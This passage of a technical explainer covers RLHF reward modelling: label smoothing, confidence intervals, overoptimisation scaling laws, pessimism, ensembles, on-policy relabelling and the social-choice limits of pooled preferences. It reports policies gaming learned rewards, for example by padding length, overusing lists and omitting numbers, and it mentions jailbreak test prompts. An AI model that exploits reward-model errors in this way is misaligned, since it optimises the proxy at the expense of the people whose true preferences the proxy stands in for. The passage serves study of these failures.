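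The method relies on the gap between two options changing at a rate proportional to their share of the dataset, while every label changes at the same rate κ. If a pair has many comparisons, its gap reaches the observed frequency before its labels change much, whereas the labels for a rare pair drift towards the model's prediction before the gap has grown much. In the three-option example, the labels on options 1 and 2 produce a gap of about 1, while the label favouring option 3 fades.

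Zhu and colleagues prove that the only stationary point, where both the scores and the labels stop changing, gives all options the same score. On this analysis, training for too long would erase even the well-supported gap between options 1 and 2, so the result depends on when training stops. They also suggest a version that weights each label's loss by a measure of confidence. The true rewards are one of its stationary points, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and overfitted.

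The proof doesn't quite match the update rules above. It assumes that the labels for "a beat b" and "b beat a" soften in opposite directions, so if the first becomes 0.8 in favour of a, the second becomes 0.8 in favour of b. Under the printed rule, both move towards the same prediction. Once every label equals the model's prediction, the gradient is zero whatever the scores are, so nothing changes.

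Adding up the changes over a whole run shows where the printed rules lead. Suppose each option has its own score, all scores start at zero, the steps are small, and each update uses all n labels. A score changes by α/n times the total difference between labels and predictions, and the labels change by κ times the same difference in the opposite direction. At the end, each score therefore satisfies

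r(i) = α/(nκ) · (observed wins − predicted wins)

The method gives the same estimate as a ridge penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance α/(nκ). Both rank option 1 first when this variance is below 2/3, so with 1,001 labels, κ must be greater than α/667. Both can also keep a truly better option from ranking first. The equivalence doesn't extend to a neural network whose features change during training, so the experiments with networks are a separate test.

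The researchers first tried the method on 60 simulated labels covering 10 and 20 options. Its loss on new comparisons kept falling until training converged, while maximum likelihood overfitted. Their settings of α = 0.01 and κ = 0.001 would correspond to a prior variance of 0.17 if each update used all 60 labels. They ran only one random seed because the results vary heavily with the sampled labels, but that variation is a reason to run many more seeds.

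They then used smoothing to retrain the three reward models (125 million to 3 billion parameters) that had overfitted after one or two passes through the HH-RLHF pairs, and this time the loss kept falling. The largest models benefited most from the extra passes, perhaps because they estimated the new labels more accurately. Policies trained on the smoothed reward models also kept improving for longer. After each pass, the researchers restored the version that did best on separate validation data, because badly updated labels can make a model worse.

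The same 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the simulated labels and scored the resulting policies. The results show that smoothing can reduce overfitting to random noise, but they don't show how smoothing works on rare kinds of prompt where human preferences differ from the usual pattern.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also output a probability for each possible rating of an answer, which lets it express uncertainty about a single answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes these probabilities from a language model's own predictions of the next word, restricted to a set of ratings. If the ratings of two answers are independent, the chance that the chosen answer gets the higher rating is

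P(chosen over rejected) = Σₛ p(s | chosen) · Σₜ<ₛ p(t | rejected)

Training maximises this probability over the labelled pairs. The paper proposes using the variance of the ratings to measure the model's confidence, with higher variance meaning lower confidence.

In the three-option example, the variance can be misleading. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 10. The model can fit all the labels as well as possible by always rating option 1 as 5 and option 3 as 10, and rating option 2 as 1 with probability 0.73 and as 8 with probability 0.27. The misleading label still puts option 3 on top, although the scale limits its lead. Option 3's rating has no variance, even though the option has only one label. The well-tested option 2 has a wide distribution because people disagree about it. Other distributions fit equally well, but the training objective doesn't make an option's distribution wider when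 the option has fewer labels.

The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o and 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model from DeepSeek. However, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four, and the underlying language models differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a distribution. The scores also measure accuracy, so they aren't evidence that the variance identifies cases with few labels.

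### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could change with a different sample of labels. Under Laplace's prior, after one win for option 3, the chance that its true win probability is below x is x². The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.16 to 0.99, which corresponds to a lead between −1.7 and 4.4. (Strictly, this is a credible interval, because it uses a prior.) Option 1 still has a one-in-four chance of being better. The estimated lead of 0.69 ranks option 3 first, but the interval includes the true lead of −1, so the order is unsettled.

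The usual intervals for Bradley-Terry scores assume that the estimates follow a bell curve, which requires plenty of data. One result for sparse graphs requires at least (n ln n)² comparisons per linked pair, or about 212,000 for n = 100 options. Fang and colleagues report that other proofs avoid this requirement. They also report methods for putting intervals on ranks, including a 2025 proposal that doesn't need the bell curve. But in their September 2026 survey, they call inference "largely undeveloped" for models that combine a separate score for each option with feature weights.

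Intervals for an ordinary weighted sum of known features are well understood. With the Gaussian prior, the standard error of the gap between two answers whose features differ by z is

√( zᵀ · (Information + I/τ²)⁻¹ · z )

With τ² = 1, the weight on the medicine warning has a standard error of 1 with no labeled pairs and 0.53 with ten. A developer could apply the same formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, but it treats the features feeding into that layer as fixed and correct. If the network doesn't represent the warning at all, the formula can give a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

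The interval does not change the estimate, so the developer still has to decide what to do about option 3. They could collect more labels or, before training a policy, lower the reward of answers with wide intervals.

| Method | What it assumes | Effect on a rarely compared option | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | Extreme probabilities are unlikely | Finite gap, but one label can still put it first | Almost no computation; choosing c and which pairs get the counts |
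| Gaussian prior | Scores cluster around a common value | Moves it towards that value, even if it is truly exceptional | One extra term in the loss; choosing the variance |
| Partial pooling | Rare groups resemble common ones | Moves it towards the group mean, most strongly when labels are few | Defining groups; enough of them to estimate the variance |
| Vote-based soft labels | Each vote is a comparison of the two answers | Finite gap, but a one-vote pair can count for as much as a well-tested one | Several votes per pair |
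| Iterative data smoothing | Early predictions are better than rare labels | Its labels fade before its score moves far | Several passes; tuning two speeds; validation labels |
| Distribution over ratings | Ratings of different answers are independent | Can give it a confident top rating after one win | Training a different kind of reward model |
| Confidence interval | The model and its features are correct | Leaves the estimate unchanged but shows how uncertain it is | Extra computation; difficult for neural networks |

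## What happens when a system is trained to maximise the estimated reward?

Training a policy to maximise estimated reward favours answers whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose 100 answers all have a true reward of 0, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. The highest of the 100 estimates averages 0.25 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.5 if the standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate is biased upwards, even though the estimate for each individual answer is unbiased, because it usually belongs to an answer with a large positive error.

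Rarely labelled answers have the noisiest estimates, so they get the highest estimate far more often than expected from their share of the answers. For evenly matched answers, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 400 labels, while a standard error of 1 requires only about four. If 90 such answers have standard errors of 0.1 and ten have standard errors of 1, one of those ten gets the highest estimate more than 99% of the time.

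Choosing among equally good answers does no harm. When answers differ in quality, the damage depends on the noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for true rewards and independent errors that both follow bell curves. With errors that average zero, it is

expected true reward = average + (estimate − average) · Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(error) )

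If the two variances are equal, half of an answer's estimated advantage is real. The best of 100 answers then has an estimate of about 3.5 standard deviations above average and a true reward of about 1.8. Under these assumptions, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true reward, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this effect alone can't explain why true reward falls in their experiments.

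Unequal noise violates their assumptions. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 99% of answers and 3 for the other 1%. An answer with an estimate of 2 is probably well measured, and its expected true reward is 1.95. An answer with an estimate of 5 is almost certainly noisy, and its expected true reward is 0.52. A policy that keeps searching for higher estimates will eventually choose answers with lower expected true reward.

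### Loosening the KL penalty

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), as before, so a smaller β favours the answers with the highest estimates more strongly. In the three-option example, with half a win added in each direction to each compared pair, options 1, 2 and 3 have estimated rewards of 1, 0 and 2.1. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the starting model gives options 1 and 2 49.5% of the time each and option 3 only 1% of the time. Weakening the penalty then has this effect:

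| β | Share of option 1 | Share of option 3 | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 70% | 4% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 14% | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 62% | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.10 | 0.001 |

At first the policy mostly shifts probability from option 2 to option 1, which is a real improvement. Option 3 is initially too rare to matter, but its probability grows faster than the others' and it eventually dominates. Estimated reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only estimated reward would see steady progress.

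### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking this curve in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against the smaller models with no KL penalty.

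They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, which moves the answers a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

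The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved gold reward substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not improve it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

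The same kind of curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

Overoptimisation still appears in recent experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers from small Gemma models. The plain Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley-Terry picks lowest.

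Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. They treat answers as random draws from a bell curve of true rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

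σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence of about ln(pM), which is about 7 when pM is 1,000 and about 14 when pM is a million. In this example, having a thousand times as many labels only doubles the recommended divergence and raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

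They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain reached, and ln M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore supports slow growth in gains more strongly than it supports the exact formula. They also used the gold reward to find the best stopping point, which a developer with only human labels can't find as precisely.

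The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping, in that the gold reward at a given divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found a larger benefit with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without a penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised quickly unless the learning rate was very low, while training with the penalty stayed stable at a rate ten times higher. These findings are compatible, because a penalty that only stops the policy earlier is still useful when the true reward can't be observed.

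### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

The KL penalty discourages every move away from the starting model, including moves that thousands of labels support. Pessimism is more selective because it lowers an answer's estimated reward by a margin that is larger when there are fewer relevant labels.

Zhu and colleagues gave a version for rewards that are weighted sums of features in 2023. Let φ be an answer's features and v the features of a reference answer, and let S again be the average of z zᵀ over the labelled pairs. The pessimistic reward is

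θ̂ᵀ(φ − v) − f · √( (φ − v)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v) )

where f is the square root of the right-hand side of their error bound on the fitted weights. This is the lowest reward the answer could have under any weights within the bound. For a feature that varies independently of the others and differs in m pairs, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√m.

In the three-option example, we can use a margin of 2/√m and measure scores from option 1, since Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features as the reference. Option 3 led by 1.10 but appeared in only one comparison, so its pessimistic score is 1.10 − 2 = −0.90. Option 2's score drops by only 0.06. Option 1 now ranks first for any value of β.

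The guarantee follows from the error bound. When the bound holds, no policy's pessimistic reward exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic reward, so its true reward is at least the best policy's pessimistic reward, which is at most twice the margin below the best policy's true reward. The loss therefore depends on how well the labels cover the best policy's answers, and large errors on other answers don't increase it. In the cases where Zhu and colleagues proved that plain maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many labels it uses, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

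The proof keeps the error bound's assumptions, including the limit on the size of the weights. Zhu and colleagues tried pessimism without such a limit in the single-seed simulation they also used to test iterative data smoothing. Pessimism still overoptimised, and they suspect this was because the scores were unbounded. The margin they subtracted depended only on how often each option was compared, so it stayed finite while training pushed the scores of rarely compared options towards infinity. For example, if option 3 is already 10 points ahead, subtracting 2 leaves it 8 points ahead. Pessimism therefore also needs a prior or some other limit on the scores.

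### Ensembles

In a neural network, the features change during training, and computing an exact margin is difficult. An ensemble is an easier substitute. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels, starting from different random seeds, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, optimising the average still led to overoptimisation, but optimising the lowest score or the variance-penalised average did not. These two methods improved final performance by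 up to about 75% over single reward models. In reinforcement learning, they needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. The researchers caution that the lowest score can be too conservative.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human-labelled data. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task. Before combining scores, they had to set the arbitrary constant in each model, because the lowest of five scores is meaningless otherwise. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 answers.

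Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. The summaries they picked beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Policies still exploited errors that all five members shared. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

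Changing only the random seed is a poor way to produce disagreement between reward models. A Bradley-Terry model with fixed features and a Gaussian prior has only one best set of weights, so five fits from five seeds would be identical. Their variance would be zero even if the data contained a single label, when uncertainty is greatest. Neural networks do learn different weights from different seeds, but mostly because of their random starting points and pretraining, and they may still extrapolate in the same direction.

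Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in the last layer, and others whose members each have a small set of their own adjustments throughout the network. The second kind resisted overoptimisation better when the two were compared. In both kinds, the members still share their pretraining, so Eisenstein and colleagues' criticism probably applies to them too.

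### Labelling the policy's own answers

Another remedy is to have labellers compare answers from the current policy. At β = 0.25 in the three-option example, the policy gives option 1 38% of the time and option 3 62% of the time. If labellers compare 100 random pairs of its answers, about 46 pairs will contain both options, and option 1 should win about 34 of them. Together with the one misleading label, these results give an estimated gap of ln(34/13) = 0.96 in favour of option 1, close to the true gap of 1. Among 100 random pairs of the starting model's answers, only about one would contain both options.

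At β = 0.1, nearly every pair would consist of two copies of option 3, and only about one in 600 would be useful. Developers therefore need to collect fresh labels while the policy still varies its answers.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated rounds of preference learning. They compare the current policy with a target policy, the one that would be best under the true reward and the KL penalty. They measure coverage by the smallest number C for which no combination of features varies more than C times as much in the target's answers as in the current policy's. C can be very large at the start. Each sufficiently large batch of labels moves the policy closer to the target, which lowers C and makes the next batch more informative.

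In the worst case, reducing the error in the policy's parameters to ε takes at least on the order of C/ε² labels on the starting model's answers. With fresh labels each round, C · ln(1/ε) are enough. If C is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, that is 100 million labels against 46,000, ignoring constant factors. But the second formula can't hold for arbitrarily small errors. Even with ideal coverage, a choice between two answers gives at most 0.25 units of information about their score gap, so the number of labels must eventually grow as 1/ε². The theory also assumes known features, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a target policy that the system can represent. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, fresh labels gave better results than a fixed dataset, and the results improved steadily from round to round.

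Gao and colleagues had earlier used their curve to estimate the benefit of relabelling. If k rounds of relabelling divide the distance d equally, and a and b stay the same, the final gold reward is b · d · ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern in later experiments, where retraining the reward model on updated feedback slowed overoptimisation but each further round helped less.

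### Good answers that are rare

One objection to pessimism is that it suppresses good answers along with bad ones, since both may be rare. Only ten labelled pairs had the warning about two dangerous medicines in one answer but not the other, so the warning's estimated weight has a standard error of 0.63. Suppose its true and estimated weights are both 1, which means 73% of people prefer the warning. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the weight to −0.26. The reward model would then penalise the warning, and the policy would learn to leave it out.

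The guarantee doesn't answer this objection, because it is weak when the labels barely cover the best policy's answers. Zhu and colleagues' 2023 paper suggests a better reply, which is to use the margin to choose which pairs to label next. The pairs whose feature differences have the largest margins are the ones the data cover worst. Labelling a hundred more pairs that differ in the warning would cut the two-standard-error margin from 1.26 to 0.38 and, if the estimate stayed at 1, raise the pessimistic weight to 0.62.

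Developers would have to seek out those pairs. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward stops writing warnings, so almost none of its newly labelled answers would contain one.

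## What does a single score mean when labellers disagree?

Most of the calculations so far have treated labellers as if they shared one set of scores and differed only by chance. Suppose instead that 70% of them have a score gap of +1 for answer A over answer B, and the other 30% have a gap of −4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second group chooses it 1.8% of the time. The pooled frequency is

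0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

so a reward model fitted to everyone's labels puts A ahead by 0.07. But the mean gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B.

The pooled frequency combines how many people prefer an option with how strongly they prefer it, but beyond a certain point, stronger preferences barely change it. If the minority's gap doubled to −8, the mean gap would fall from −0.5 to −1.7, but the frequency would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512, because the minority already chooses B 98% of the time.

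Very different populations therefore produce the same labels:

| Population | Share choosing A | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% have a gap of +1, 30% have −4 | 0.517 | −0.50 |
| Everyone has a gap of +0.07 | 0.517 | +0.07 |
| 51.7% have a gap of +10, 48.3% have −10 | 0.517 | +0.34 |

Collecting one label each from a million more people would make the 0.517 estimate very precise, but the data would still fit all three rows. Taking the mean also assumes that a gap of 4 for one person matters four times as much as a gap of 1 for another, although a large gap shows only that the person's choice is predictable.

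### The average win rate

If labellers compare all pairs equally often and every option has its own score, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the pooled labels by maximum likelihood ranks the options by average win rate. This holds even if the labels don't follow the model.

The proof starts from the win-matching rule. With equal numbers of comparisons, each option i satisfies

Σⱼ (observed share of i over j) = Σⱼ P(i over j)

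where P is the fitted model's prediction. Suppose option a has a higher fitted score than option b. The model then gives a a better chance than b against every third option. When a and b meet, it gives a more than one half and b less. So a's predicted total is higher than b's, and because predicted and observed totals match, a's average win rate is higher too. Options with equal scores have equal totals, so the two rankings are identical.

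*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a ridge penalty doesn't change the order, because the difference it creates between observed and predicted win rates also rises with the score.

Ranking by average win rate is a voting method called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the result back nearly a century. Zermelo's paper already contains the matching equation. Bradley and Terry, and then Ford, rediscovered it, and two later papers restated it, all assuming that choices follow the model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues came closest to the general version, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF.

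Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, although only 45% do. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also give the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

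Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an option's average win rate equals its percentile among the options, averaged over all the labellers. This is why win rates don't reflect how strongly labellers feel. An answer comes last on a person's list whether they find it disastrous or merely like it least, so it lowers the average by the same amount.

Labellers can exploit this. If the 55% pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF labellers may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

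Some developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, a practice that Halpern and colleagues report in many prominent systems. A model fitted to these majority labels ranks options by how many rivals they beat by majority, which is called the Copeland rule. In this example, A comes first with two majority wins to B's one. The majority labels all fit the order A, B, C, so the maximum-likelihood scores would be infinite without a penalty. Keeping only the majority's choice also removes the difference between a 55% majority and a unanimous one. In the earlier population, 51.7% support for A would become 100%, and the data would no longer reflect the minority with a gap of −4.

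Both rankings assume that every option has its own score. A reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose length is the only feature and people usually choose the longer answer. The fitted weight on length is then positive, so the model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one even if every labeller chose the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that weighted sums of several features can fail in the same way under a broad family of training losses, including the usual one.

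### Two kinds of labeller

A better method of fitting can't recover the mean scores from pooled labels. Procaccia and colleagues prove this for a choice between two options and a population with two equally common kinds of labeller. Even when the observed frequencies equal the true ones, for any method and any distance there are two sets of scores, one for each kind of labeller, whose mean is further than that distance from the method's answer. Shifting all the scores by a constant doesn't help.

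Suppose two kinds of labeller, in equal numbers, together choose A over B 60% of the time. Both kinds might have a score gap of 0.41 between A and B, which makes the mean gap 0.41. Or the first kind might choose A 99.9999% of the time, a gap of 13.8, while the second chooses it 20% of the time, a gap of −1.4. The pooled frequency is still 60%, but the mean gap is 6.2. Making the first kind more certain raises the mean without limit and leaves the pooled frequency almost unchanged. Any method that uses only the pooled frequency has to give the same answer for all these populations.

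In this example, the method gets the order of the options right but the size of the gap wrong. With two options and two equally common kinds of labeller, the order is always right, because the two kinds' probabilities of choosing an option add up to more than 1 exactly when their gaps add up to more than 0. When one kind is more common, as in the population with gaps of +1 and −4, the order can also be wrong. Even when the order is right, the size matters in RLHF because the reward is traded off against a KL penalty.

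Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for any method that always gives the same scores for the same data, there is some population whose mean utilities rank the options differently from those scores. This holds for any number of options, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Their proof, however, lets people differ in any way. Procaccia and colleagues point out that other researchers have shown how to recover both sets of scores when the population is known to consist of two Bradley-Terry models and there are enough options.

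### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Family income is hidden context here because the reward model's only inputs are the question and the answer. If the well-off users make up 80% of labellers, answers that mention the grant win only 20% of comparisons, however much the other 20% of users need them.

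The hidden fact can also be which instructions the labeller was given. In HH-RLHF, labellers chose the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest, but the combined dataset given to a reward model doesn't record which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

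| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over ratings | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a distribution of utilities. The spread is meant to show disagreement, so it should remain even with unlimited data. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt might get a high utility under one set of instructions and a low utility under the other. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution penalises such answers. The jailbreak rate fell to 13.4%, about half the standard model's rate, but accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower.

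The researchers also measured what share of the variation in utility the answers themselves explain. The share was 0.63 for the helpful data, 0.53 for the harmless data and 0.41 for both together. In a second version, which gives each answer a bell curve of utilities, the shares were 0.89, 0.77 and 0.53. In both versions, the share was lowest for the combined data, reflecting the disagreement added by mixing the two halves. But 0.53 is the lowest figure in one version and the middle figure in the other, so a developer with only one dataset and no comparison couldn't tell much from the number.

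The bell-curve version wouldn't help with the 70–30 population. Bell curves are symmetric, so if more than half of the labels favour A, the fitted mean for A must be higher than the mean for B. The version in the table allows lopsided distributions, but we can't tell from the labels on one pair which shape is right.

### How much welfare is lost

A method that can't find the best option may still find a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the log-odds of a user choosing x over y are η times the difference in utility. A larger η means more predictable choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion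 of 2 means that users could get as little as half the achievable average utility.

They build their worst case from a small group with strong preferences. With η = 5, suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority chooses A over another answer 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.8% of the time, so A wins

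0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves. A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the pooled frequencies distinguishes A. If there are many answers, any method that sees one comparison per user will probably pick one of the others and lose a factor of 2.5.

In general, no method with one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

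(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many answers. Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the answer with the highest average win rate, and its distortion is at most the square of this expression.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
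| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more predictable. Noisy choices give information about how strong a preference is, because someone with a weak preference sometimes picks the other option. When everyone always picks their favourite, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

Gölz and colleagues prove that a KL limit can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with η when the starting model rarely writes the answer that dominated the labelled comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by training a policy against rival policies until no rival's answers would win more than half of the comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level in the table, with or without a KL limit.

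That guarantee covers the worst case, and Nash learning doesn't do better in every population. It would still choose A in the 70–30 example, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons, and it would choose A over the widely acceptable B in the three-answer example. Its advantage is clearest when majority preferences form a cycle, because it can mix several answers where a score would have to rank them.

### Who the labellers are

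The pooled frequency depends on how many labellers come from each group. If the group with a gap of −4 made up 10% of labellers, 66% of labels would favour A. B would get most of the labels only if the group exceeded about 32% of labellers, although the mean gap favours B once the group exceeds 20%. A developer who recruits a few too many or too few people from one group can therefore reverse a close result.

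Early pools of labellers were small or chosen because they were easy to recruit. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors. The 289 people in the kidney survey came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Freedman and colleagues report that they ranged in age from 19 to 70 and in politics from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, but that range doesn't make the sample representative.

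Later projects recruited labellers more deliberately. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, used a demographically balanced group and conversations about values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) call PRISM the most diverse open dataset before their own. They first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values. On one dimension, for instance, one was religious or traditional, one secular and one balanced.

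In all five countries, the average person was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. A dataset with the right number of people from each country would therefore still contain much of the disagreement. Some of the spread is due to chance, because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions in the analysis.

Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences that were at least as secular and at least as self-expressive as the least extreme model's answers. An AI judge classified the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of test cases.

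The dataset that followed, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. With ten choices, the standard error for a 50–50 split is 16 percentage points, which is too large to show precisely how opinion divides on one set. But the dataset also includes choices by the same people across many conversations. That may be more useful, because a perfectly representative pool of people who gave one label each would still produce the 0.517 in the 70–30 example.

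### Two answers from the same person

A second label from each person can distinguish populations that look identical with one label each. Suppose labellers in the first example compare A and B twice and make each choice independently. If everyone is nearly indifferent, a labeller's two choices agree 50% of the time. If 70% of labellers have a gap of +1 and 30% have a gap of −4, the two choices agree 71% of the time on average.

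Real people remember their first answer, so repeating the question wouldn't work this neatly. Labels on different pairs can serve the same purpose if the pairs share features. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under some conditions on how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. They also mention asking people to choose the best of three answers, and recording response times, which can indicate how strong a preference is.

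With such data, a developer can fit a mixture of reward models. Each of H groups has its own scores, and the model predicts

P(i over j) = Σₕ ωₕ / ( 1 + exp( −( rₕ(i) − rₕ(j) ) ) )

where ωₕ is the share of people in group h and rₕ is that group's score function. The developer can define groups by demographics or let the model infer them from the labels. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", in part because different mixtures can predict the same choices.

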